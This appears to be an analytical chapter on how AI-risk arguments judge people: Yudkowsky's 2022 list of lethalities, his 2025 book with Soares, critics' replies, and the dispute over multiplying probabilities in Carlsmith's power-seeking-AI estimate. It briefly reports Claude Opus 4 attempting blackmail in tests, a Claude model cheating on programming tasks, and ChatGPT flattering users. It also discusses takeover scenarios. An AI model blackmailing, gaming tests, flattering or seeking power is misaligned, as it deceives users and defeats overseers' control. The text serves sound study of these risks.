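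The companies' statements suggest competition as a reason for inaction more than bystander apathy. DigiconAsia reports that two of Anthropic's leaders compared a pause to arms control because it would need several laboratories in different countries to act together and could fail if one side feared falling behind. Competition is also a convenient explanation for a company that wants to continue. Axios reports that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, so a company can stop alone, at least briefly.

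The explanation also depends on how dangerous the labs think racing is. Suppose both come to believe that a lab racing alone would probably destroy itself and everyone else, so that the 4 in the table falls to 2. Each lab then does best by slowing down if it is confident that the other will too. Common knowledge of the danger would matter a great deal, as would any bias that made the labs underestimate it. Their present behaviour doesn't indicate whether they already believe this, because a lab that expects its rivals to race will race either way. It would be easier to tell if each lab could verify that the others had slowed down, because only labs that didn't believe it would still be tempted to race.

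## What the 2022 list of lethalities and the 2025 book say about the people judging AI risk

After 2008, Yudkowsky wrote less about mistakes that everybody makes and more about the people who build advanced AI, try to make it safe, or fund that work. His bleakest statement is *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, published on the website of his institute, MIRI. Most of the items concern AI itself or the difficulty of making it safe, but nine discuss people at some length.

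Yudkowsky called the list "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and wrote it for readers who already knew the basic arguments. That may be why availability, anchoring and most of the 2008 catalogue are missing from it. Those biases might explain why a newcomer dismisses the danger, but he was now criticising people who had accepted it and, in his view, were still getting it wrong.

### Misjudging the machine and mistraining it

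In item 2 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky returns to his 2008 complaint that people think of Einstein when they hear "intelligence". He adds that people mostly take "smart" and "intelligent" to refer to status. He thinks "superintelligence" sounds to most people like somebody at the top of the social ladder who "went to double college", and they can't see why such a person would be dangerous. He blames much of the world's failure to panic on the lack of a word for the kind of thinking that gets things done.

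He cites no experiment, but one would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same machine to two groups, calling it "superintelligent" for one and listing what it can do for the other, then ask both how dangerous it is. He does mention critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, began predicting protein structures accurately. Those critics underestimated what a machine could do, but he was using protein folding to argue that an AI could build deadly nanomachines, which would take much more than predicting protein structures.

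Companies train chatbots partly by having people compare answers and rewarding the system for the kind they prefer. In item 20, Yudkowsky points out that these raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns their preferences perfectly also learns their mistakes. Biases here become defects in the system itself, whereas the 2008 catalogue describes how they distort people's estimates of a danger.

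Taking the majority of many ratings removes scattered mistakes, but it makes a mistake that most raters are prone to nearly certain. Suppose raters compare a correct but unwelcome answer with a flattering wrong one, and each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the flattery. The majority of 1,001 independent ratings will then reward the wrong answer almost every time. If each rater instead had a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer, the majority would almost always be right.

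Item 20 has some support from later events. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that chatbots were still flattering their users in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide. Systems that learned to please fallible people might well behave like this. The flattery is evidence that systems learn their raters' errors, but only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's much stronger conclusion that a system perfectly maximising its raters' approval would kill them.

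### Optimists who never grow old

Item 37 is about inexperience. Young scientists and entrepreneurs often take on a hard problem optimistically, ignore the warnings of older colleagues, and learn from experience that it is much harder than they thought. In time they become the cynical veterans whom the next generation ignores. Yudkowsky's example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field. Its organisers thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

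Psychologists would recognise researchers' early optimism as the planning fallacy, but the students who underestimated how long their theses would take at least found out that they were wrong. If the first serious failure of a powerful AI kills everyone, no researcher will survive to learn from it. Yudkowsky therefore advises researchers to adopt now the opinion they can expect to hold after more experience.

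This follows from a rule of probability. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that a safety method will work. She also believes that nine out of ten people in her position drop to 20% once they run into difficulties, while the tenth rises to 95%. Her estimate today should be

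0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5%.

The rule is sound, but the conclusion depends on the "nine out of ten", and Yudkowsky gives no count of how often early optimists turn out to be wrong. Some beginners succeed, as the Wright brothers did. The same rule can also make a pessimist more hopeful, because someone who thinks that most early alarms about new technologies fade as people learn to handle them should already be less alarmed.

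Elsewhere in the list, he writes that a scientific education doesn't prepare people for problems where no authority can tell them whether they are right. He also warns that operators who have handled only safe systems will have no experience with a dangerous one. Both points are reasonable, and neither depends on a particular bias.

### A field that cannot judge itself

The last six items describe AI safety as a failing field. Yudkowsky writes that people in it choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, publish a paper claiming success and get more funding. He thinks the field has no way to recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. He doesn't think hiring famous scientists from other subjects would help much, because they made their names where results quickly show who is right. The funders couldn't tell these scientists' good work from bad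 unless he evaluated it himself. He would have slightly more hope in large payments to people who have already done something useful.

He also says he can immediately find holes in every existing plan. In a world that was going to survive, he says, people would look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to others, and half of those who went into string theory would have gone into alignment.

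Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly his own experience. He says he worked out these problems without anyone prompting him, and that after twenty-one years he was still the only person writing such a list. He says reading the list can't make someone a core researcher, because a core researcher has to be able to write it unprompted, and he doesn't know how to teach that ability. This is a large loss of confidence in education since 2008, when he recommended teaching people about biases as well as the relevant science.

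Readers of the forum LessWrong answered Yudkowsky at length. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, cited earlier writing on many of the points and named five more difficulties off the top of his head. Yudkowsky replied that he had been trying, to some extent, to list more central difficulties. If so, the test of who belongs in the field depends on what he considers central.

Another reader doubted his claim that he had needed no prompting, because it fitted badly with his essays about how his views had changed. The bias chapter, where he recalls that AI did not worry him until he worked through the details, supports this doubt. Some of the people he criticises may be partway through the same process.

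A third reader told Yudkowsky that insulting possible allies was counterproductive. He answered that he had spent years being politer and less personal, and that people had nodded along and gone on with their lives. One reader said the harsher tone had changed their life decisions. These are a few comments from people who chose to reply, so they can't show which tone works better on readers who didn't.

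The most substantial reply came from Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. He agreed that many projects in the field make no progress on the key difficulties, because researchers drift towards whatever problems they can solve. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to judge other researchers' ability by their failure to write such a list. Christiano considered the list mostly rhetoric and teaching, and did not think others should have made writing it a priority. A report from his research centre had described at least ten difficulties of the same kind, about half of which were not on Yudkowsky's list. He also doubted that a world that survived AI would have the sort of plan Yudkowsky was looking for, or that Yudkowsky knew what successful plans look like in practice.

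Christiano's partial agreement is better evidence for item 38 than Yudkowsky's own account, because Christiano disagreed with him about so much else. An outsider would have to take on trust the claim that only Yudkowsky can reliably tell good work from bad, because nobody else could check it. Yudkowsky had warned readers about this kind of trust in 2008. If the field attracts people who want to publish successes, as the argument from selection holds, it also attracts people who already believe AI is dangerous, and they may overestimate the danger for the same reasons as Woocher's analysts of coups and massacres.

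### What changed after 2008

| | 2008 bias chapter | 2022 list | 2025 book and its website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Mental habits that all people share | Inexperience, career incentives and a lack of self-criticism | Optimism, money and growing used to risk |
| Who commits it | Anyone who judges a risk | Mainly safety researchers, their funders and AI companies | Mainly executives and engineers at AI companies |
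| Evidence offered | Published experiments | The author's observations and a few cases from history | Historical cases, executives' statements and some psychology |
| Remedy | Learn about biases as well as the science | Attack one's own plans, and reward good work afterwards | Stop building superintelligence |

In 2008, a reader who doubted Yudkowsky could look up the experiments, and other psychologists could repeat them. This made it possible to find out that some of the results were weaker than he had said. It is much harder to test whether a research field is producing noise. One way would be to have independent experts rate its papers without knowing who wrote them, and later check which papers proved useful.

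The newer charges have the advantage of being more specific. A difference in salary or experience might explain why two well-informed people disagree about AI, which a bias that everyone shares can't do. The list also mostly keeps to the order he recommended in 2008, with the technical arguments first and the failings of the people who reject them afterwards. But he sometimes criticizes readers before they have objected. In item 15 he predicts that they will "rationalize" their way out of his comparison between training an AI and human evolution. Anyone who accepts this prediction will tend to see a reader with a good objection to the comparison as making excuses.

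The most important change is in the proposed remedy. In 2008, Yudkowsky hoped to improve the judgment of the people who decide whether a technology is safe. By 2025, he and Soares wanted governments to take that decision away from them.

### Disasters that people could not believe

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the people behind AI mainly in two chapters. Chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", is about how companies try to align their systems, and its title takes up the comparison with alchemists in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI. Chapter 12, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", is about why people play down catastrophic risks.

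Yudkowsky and Soares argue in chapter 12 that people struggle to believe in a disaster, even after it has begun, if those in authority have insisted that it can't happen. They give Chernobyl and the *Titanic* as examples. At Chernobyl in 1986, senior staff insisted for hours that the reactor was intact, although pieces of its graphite core lay on the ground outside. The first lifeboats left the *Titanic* with many empty seats, partly because passengers felt safer on the ship.

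These are good examples of people ignoring danger they could see, but both come from a list of known disasters, so they can't show how often people who stay calm are right. Passengers who trusted their ship were right on most voyages. The examples also fit AI poorly in one respect, because the owners of the *Titanic* had advertised its safety, whereas several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their product might kill everyone.

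Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme on the psychology of moral failure, reviewed the book. Because qualified experts disagree about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, the reviewers assessed only the book's claims about human behaviour. They say the book offers two explanations for that behaviour. The first is incentives. AI researchers can hope for riches and glory, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite Upton Sinclair's remark that a man finds it hard to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. The second is optimism, which the book describes as normal in the early days of a science.

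The reviewers add their own explanations. One is that people respond more to tangible things than abstract ones. An investor can easily picture a rival getting ahead, but can hardly picture how a machine that doesn't yet exist would take over. Another is the sunk cost effect, in which people continue a project after it has stopped making sense because they have already spent heavily on it. The reviewers also quote the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thinks the strongest motive is the fear of missing out.

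These are plausible descriptions of an industry spending billions of dollars on a race. But the reviewers decline to say whether the danger is real, then conclude that psychological factors are driving people "recklessly forward". A company that invests heavily in a safe and useful technology would show the same love of profit, optimism and fear of rivals. Calling the industry reckless requires first showing that its technology is dangerous.

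### Why would anyone build it?

Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest psychological account in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page on the book's website. They try to answer the obvious objection that people wouldn't build superintelligence if it would kill everyone, including them.

The 2025 book first gives a cynical answer based on incentives. A researcher at OpenAI may believe that somebody will destroy the world whatever she does, and that she might as well earn a large salary in the meantime. The book accepts that incentives are part of the explanation but treats them as overemphasized, because inventors have often harmed themselves by mistake. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker, argued that the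 link between cigarettes and lung cancer might not be causal, and he died of colon cancer.

Fisher is a weaker case than the others. Yudkowsky and Soares say that long-term smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than non-smokers. If Fisher was typical, the chance that smoking caused his cancer was 0.39 / 1.39, or about 28%. A collection of unlucky inventors also doesn't show how common such people are. But it does answer the objection, because it shows that wanting to stay alive doesn't always stop clever people from making a fatal mistake.

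Unlike Midgley and Fisher, many heads of AI companies acknowledge the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent, and stressed that this left a 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything would go fine. They compare this with bridges, which engineers generally design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's figure is at least 10,000 times as high, for a far worse disaster. They call his attitude "a radical case of scope neglect" and cite research on it by Kahneman and colleagues.

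The comparison is alarming, but it doesn't establish scope neglect. To show that, one would have to ask the same person about a small disaster and a large one. Amodei may also be thinking about the difference his company makes. Suppose he believes that the chance of losing all 8 billion people is 25% if Anthropic stays out of the race, and 20% if it takes part, because it is more careful than its rivals. By taking part, he would expect to save 5% of 8 billion people, or 400 million lives. That belief may well be wrong, and it would be very convenient for him, but he would be taking full account of the scale of the disaster.

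Researchers and the public may also understand the number differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher who gives a 10% chance of doom may be expressing enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while almost nobody outside the field would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares fairly reply that a guess can be too low as easily as too high. Such uncertainty is also a reason to hold back, as it would be for an engineer who had no idea whether a bridge would stand.

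### Getting used to risk

Their better explanation is that AI researchers have grown used to dangers that would horrify other engineers. Their strongest evidence concerns anaesthetists. From the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from anaesthesia, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades even though anaesthetists studied the deaths extensively. In the 1980s, they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and reduced the rate about a hundredfold. The researchers Hyman and Silver suggest that anaesthetists had accepted the earlier rate because it was low compared with the rest of medicine.

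In this example, a whole profession tolerated deaths it could have prevented, despite having good information and every reason to care. The example also fits the airport safety experiment, in which people judged a number by what they could compare it with. An AI researcher whose colleagues put the risk at 20% may feel reassured by a private estimate of 10%. But the anaesthetists eventually prevented such deaths by improving their methods while still using anaesthesia, so a reader could take the case as grounds for stricter standards instead of a ban.

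Yudkowsky and Soares also return to the planning fallacy. An experienced contractor might reliably say that one bridge project in five runs into trouble, but a contractor who has never built a bridge and dismisses engineers' letters about specific faults in the plan has no basis for the same figure. They think AI executives resemble the second contractor and tend to fall in love with one appealing idea that seems to make the problem easy. They compare this with Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for cancer. As with item 37, the comparison is a good reason to distrust the executives' numbers, but it is less helpful for working out the right number.

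### Belief without feeling

The clearest link with the 2008 catalogue is a long quotation from the 2006 draft, the "separate magisterium" passage about people who discuss human extinction "with perfect calm". Yudkowsky originally wrote it about anyone who hears of an existential risk, but he and Soares now apply it to the heads of AI companies.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is a remark Sam Altman made before he helped found OpenAI. He predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "there will be great companies" first. They say the remark has a "missing mood", a phrase they borrow from the economist Bryan Caplan, because someone who truly expected everyone to die would show grief or horror. They guess that some people who talk like this want to sound visionary and unworried, and don't believe what they are saying. They think such people may accept the arguments in the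 abstract without ever picturing their friends dead.

Yudkowsky's own 2008 chapter gives a reason to be careful with this inference. He argued there that no brain can feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral. If so, even a sincere believer will sound oddly calm about eight billion deaths, and that calm is little evidence of what they believe. Looking at what people give up would be more useful. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, which might hurt his company if governments act on it, although signing is a small sacrifice compared with stopping.

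Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that people who really understood superintelligence didn't start AI companies, and that those who did had convinced themselves that everything would be fine. This is hard to test, because founding a company counts as proof that the founder didn't understand. Each of their explanations may be true of somebody, but together they fit almost anything an executive might say. On their account, an executive who denies the danger is deluding himself like Midgley, one who puts it at 20% is neglecting scope or has grown used to risk, and one who says that everyone will probably die doesn't feel it.

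They seem to recognise some of this, since they mark much of the account as guesswork and end by saying that the exact psychology doesn't matter, because people have often done profitable things that hurt them later. That claim is easier to defend than the more detailed ones, and it is close to Yudkowsky's view in 2008 that if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake.

### The pessimists' own reasoning

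Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares themselves of reasoning more like theologians than scientists. In Yudkowsky and Soares's main chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, the three found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no research on real systems.

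Barnett and colleagues also complain that no evidence could count against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its real aims. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky failed to predict that language models would be so easy to make friendly, and then said his theory had been compatible with it all along.

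One commenter on the essay answered that arguments about future machines have to rest partly on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable. That is a fair point about what evidence can exist today, but if a theory predicts good behaviour now and catastrophe later, people can't find out in time whether it is false. Another commenter thought people arguing over whether AI's aims are "alien" were missing the danger, because even a human with ordinary selfish aims might be disastrous if he became superintelligent.

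Barnett and colleagues have an obvious financial interest, and Sinclair's remark about salaries applies to them as much as to anyone. But that interest doesn't refute their argument by the standard Yudkowsky set in 2008, because a reader can check how much research the chapter contains. They also mostly follow his advice, arguing about training methods and test results rather than their opponents' motives.

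Both sides are interpreting the same incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in tests, another Claude model regularly cheated on programming tasks, and an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien motives in these cases, and in *Will there be warning shots?* they describe the world's response as "a collective shrug". They think developers have reasons to play down such evidence, even to themselves. Barnett and colleagues see rare, recognisably human faults that companies can correct in the next version. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the muted response was fairly sensible. Judging whether people were in denial therefore requires first settling what the incidents meant.

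Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a bigger shock would help. They note that governments didn't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous even after COVID, which some researchers think may have started with a laboratory accident. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, found wishful thinking about such shocks among campaigners on her own side. Many people had told her that "we just have to hope for warning shots", meaning small disasters that would win the argument for them. Her complaint is unusual because most pessimists who write about denial find it in their opponents.

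### Other pessimists

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, stayed closer to the 2008 catalogue. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he blamed some of the world's neglect of existential risks on availability and scope neglect, and some on economic and political causes. For instance, protection from extinction benefits every country and many future generations, so no single government has enough reason to pay for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, instead used *Human Compatible* (2019) to answer, one by one, the arguments that AI researchers use to dismiss the danger, such as that it is too soon to worry or that people can always switch the machine off. He also complained of tribalism, but readers can judge his answers without accepting that complaint.

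*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some idea of how common psychological explanations are. Koçak and colleagues used language models to turn each opinion about AI that guests gave in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026, into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and found nothing invented. Of the 209 conclusions about extinction, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The researchers then grouped the chains that relied on the same mechanism. The table gives the most common argument on each side, another frequent pessimistic one, and the arguments that explain opponents' views by their psychology.

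| Argument | Side | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence will pursue goals that have no place for humans | Pessimists | 14 |
| Technology is outpacing human oversight | Pessimists | 11 |
| Complacency and denial are delaying safety work | Pessimists | 6 |
| There is no credible path to superintelligence soon | Optimists | 10 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear robots | Optimists | 2 |
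| Clever men fear losing their status to AI | Optimists | 1 |
| Belief in doom resembles a religion | Optimists | 1 |

Six speakers made the argument about complacency, and much of it resembles the 2008 chapter. The argument is that people don't feel the danger and are complacent because there has been no past catastrophe. Researchers find the subject unsettling, so they avoid it, censor themselves or reason their way to a comfortable answer. Development continues without enough safeguards, until few solutions are left.

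Most conclusions rested on a single chain, so psychological explanations made up roughly one argument in twenty on each side. The two sides rarely accuse each other of bias, and do so about equally often. When Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements about extinction to their roots, about two-thirds concerned causation or predictions, 19% present facts, and 11% values.

Their example is the disagreement between Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever. Yampolskiy had earlier written a paper, "AI Risk Skepticism", on the causes of other people's doubts. In the interview analysed here, he argued that keeping a superintelligence safe permanently would be like writing the most complex program ever with no bugs and keeping it free of them for a century or more.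 LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and neither argument depends on explaining how the other man came to be wrong.

One podcast is a narrow sample because a single host chose the guests, and people may be more polite about their opponents in an interview than in private. Koçak and colleagues did not try to judge whose arguments were sound. Still, the results suggest that Yudkowsky's interest in why people misjudge AI is unusual even among pessimists, who mostly argue about AI itself.

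The warnings of September 2026 follow the same pattern. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". A gambler may know the odds, so the charge is more one of recklessness than of misjudgement. The head of alignment science at Anthropic, who stayed, agreed that AI could kill humanity. The two seem to disagree more about what to do than about whether the danger is real, much as Fermi and Szilard did in 1939. The warning from Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same week, is also about the technology. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and Axios quotes him as saying that "most people could die".

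Axios also suggests a simpler reason why outsiders might be calmer than the people giving these warnings. The laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and know something about later ones months ahead. A member of the public who underestimates AI may therefore be reasoning well from old information. Teaching that person about biases would do little good, but companies could help by publishing their information sooner.

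## The dispute over multiplying probabilities in arguments about AI doom

Each side of the argument about AI has accused the other of the conjunction fallacy or a closely related mistake. Critics say the case for doom requires several assumptions to all hold, so its overall probability is small even if each assumption is plausible. Pessimists answer that survival requires many things to go right, and that any one failure is enough to cause doom.

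Pessimists about AI were the first in this dispute to accuse others of the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, accused futurists who tell detailed stories of committing it, and in the bias chapter he made the same objection to a detailed reassurance about nanotechnology. His critics replied that an AI catastrophe is a detailed story too.

The same arithmetic applies to the argument for doom. If doom requires five things to happen, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Someone can therefore think each step is likely and still expect the conclusion to be false.

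### The multiple-stage fallacy

The pessimists' standard reply dates from March 2016, when Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, described a way to make almost any event look improbable. One lists many stages on the way to the event, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies. This Facebook post seems to be the first statement of the fallacy under that name, but he had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", so the idea is older. (Loosemore had used the same phrase in 2006 for a different complaint, about how psychologists interpret answers to the question about Linda.)

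Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

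Yudkowsky thought that three mistakes usually combine to produce such errors:

- People multiply the wrong probabilities. The figure for each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise teaches them less than seeing one.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the post, notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the last stage.
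- They avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Enough moderate numbers will make any product tiny, and someone who wants a tiny answer will be tempted to add stages.

Readers of the 2008 catalogue may be especially easy to fool in this way. The market price of 74% implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Someone who has just read about overconfidence will hesitate to write down probabilities that high. According to Arbital, knowing about the conjunction fallacy can also make an argument that multiplies many probabilities seem more persuasive.

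Silver's forecast is weak evidence that the method fails in general. Yudkowsky picked it after it had gone wrong, and events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. His better point is that Silver should have expected Trump, if he passed four stages, to have a much better than even chance at the next one.

Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them) will work. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, as he had said in a footnote. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because any civilisation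 that got that far would have cheap computers. He also had not wanted a low answer, and had decided before building the model how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

Kaufman admitted that his first version was flawed because its various categories of "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he defended the method. Companies routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step of a purchase, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the total. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters did this all the time. Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding and failing, but nobody seems to have counted them properly. Without such a count, it is fair to call the three mistakes fallacies, but the word is too strong for the method itself.

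### How correlation changes the answer

Ignoring what earlier stages reveal about later ones can greatly change a probability estimate. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if engineers fail to align a powerful AI and governments fail to contain it. Each failure looks 50% likely. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Now suppose that both depend on how careful the world is. There is an even chance that the world is careful, in which case each failure has a 10% chance, and an even chance that it is careless, in which case each has a 90% chance. Considered alone, each failure is still 50% likely. But if the engineers have failed, there is a 90% chance that the world is careless, so the chance that governments also fail rises to

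0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

The chance of both failures is therefore 0.5 × 82%, or 41%.

The effect grows with the number of stages. If a catastrophe required six such failures, someone who treated them as unrelated would calculate a probability of 1.6%, but the right answer would be about 27%.

### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known staged estimate of AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with power. He split the argument that such systems will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

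Nate Soares of MIRI, later Yudkowsky's co-author, thought the estimate much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he quickly assigned his own probabilities to the same premises.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
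| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith did not put much weight on his figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He cited Yudkowsky's warning and accepted that he might have adjusted too little for earlier premises and that adding premises tends to lower the result. He also called the estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two to account for this. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

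He also defended dividing the argument into premises, because forecasting the conclusion directly, or from only one or two premises, can hide how much has to be true for it to hold. He added that showing one method is biased does not show that another is better.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in his own probabilities for the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later changed to about 4%.

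Companies now compete to build AI agents, so the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. But treating both as certain would only double Carlsmith's original estimate, since his probabilities for the other four multiply to about 10%. Soares's probabilities for the same four multiply to 81%. Most of the gap between their estimates therefore comes from what they expect to happen once such systems can be built.

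### Soares's objections

Many of Soares's comments are about AI and the companies building it. He expected companies to deploy unsafe systems even when the flaws were visible. He also thought that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone, so people would probably not get a warning disaster of that size first. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this last point and had been considering raising his probability for the fifth premise.

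Soares also thought that the method itself had pushed Carlsmith's answer down. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each stage about 50%, so the final probability for an argument with *n* stages tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had presented his argument in both six-stage and three-stage versions, and Soares found it suspicious that his 5% lay between these values.

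The suspicion is reasonable, but this is weak evidence for it. Carlsmith's figures range from 40% to 95%, and he had deliberately made the two versions agree, so their agreement doesn't show whether the number of stages affected him. Soares's numbers are more informative. On the three-stage version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, compared with 69% on the six-stage version. He held the same beliefs both times, so the difference must come from how he divided the argument. Still, the extra stages lowered his answer by only about a tenth, and an error of that size would barely affect an estimate of 5%.

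Carlsmith had also restated the argument in terms of survival, to check whether the gloomy wording had influenced him. Soares replied that this version still let humanity survive if any one premise failed. He wanted to see a chain for survival as well, and gave an example in which humanity needs all of the following:

- at least 20 years to prepare (50%)
- an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy (75%)
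- researchers who take alignment seriously and are good at it (60%)

These multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said they were the kind of figures a person trying to seem uncertain might choose, not his own.

Someone who accepted both chains would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of survival at 22.5%. The remaining 72.5% covers cases in which each chain has at least one false premise. Suppose powerful AI arrives in ten years but is easy to align. Carlsmith's list implies that there is no catastrophe, because a premise has failed, while the other list implies that nobody survives, because there was too little time to prepare. They can't both be right, so at least one list includes a condition that isn't necessary for its outcome. Carlsmith made much the same point when he replied that humanity would surely have some chance with less than 20 years to prepare.

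He also argued that some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A good analyst splits an argument at its natural divisions and treats a cause that affects several stages as a stage of its own. In the Trump example, this would mean estimating the probability that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

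### Do the reviewers' numbers show a common cause?

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report, and their estimates of doom by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2023 an analyst compared their figures for each pair of the six stages and found that 13 of the 15 correlations were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one stage a higher probability tended to give the others higher probabilities too.

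If the 15 correlations were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive only about 0.4% of the time. But all 15 come from the same dozen or so people, so they aren't independent, as the analyst acknowledged. The analyst also left out one reviewer and had to spread Soares's figures for three stages over six.

Even a well-established correlation between reviewers' answers at different stages would not show that any reviewer had multiplied wrongly. If one person gave 90% to each of two stages and another gave 10% to each, their answers would be perfectly correlated. Yet each could have correctly allowed for the earlier stage when estimating the later one, and their final answers of 81% and 1% would follow from their beliefs.

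The correlations do matter to a reader who can't tell which reviewer to trust. Averaging those two people's figures at each stage gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, but averaging their final figures of 81% and 1% gives 41%, as in the example of the careful and careless worlds. Nine of the actual reviewers gave a figure for every stage. Averaging their figures at each stage and then multiplying gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own figures and then averaging gives 11%. Two pessimists, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, account for nearly three-quarters of the higher figure, so it mostly reflects their views and not a consensus, though it does give the reader a reason not to ignore them.

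In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested a similar common cause. He saw little connection in the world between how easy alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives, but thought the two might be linked by whether Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. On this view, someone who saw several of Yudkowsky's predictions come true should trust the next one more.

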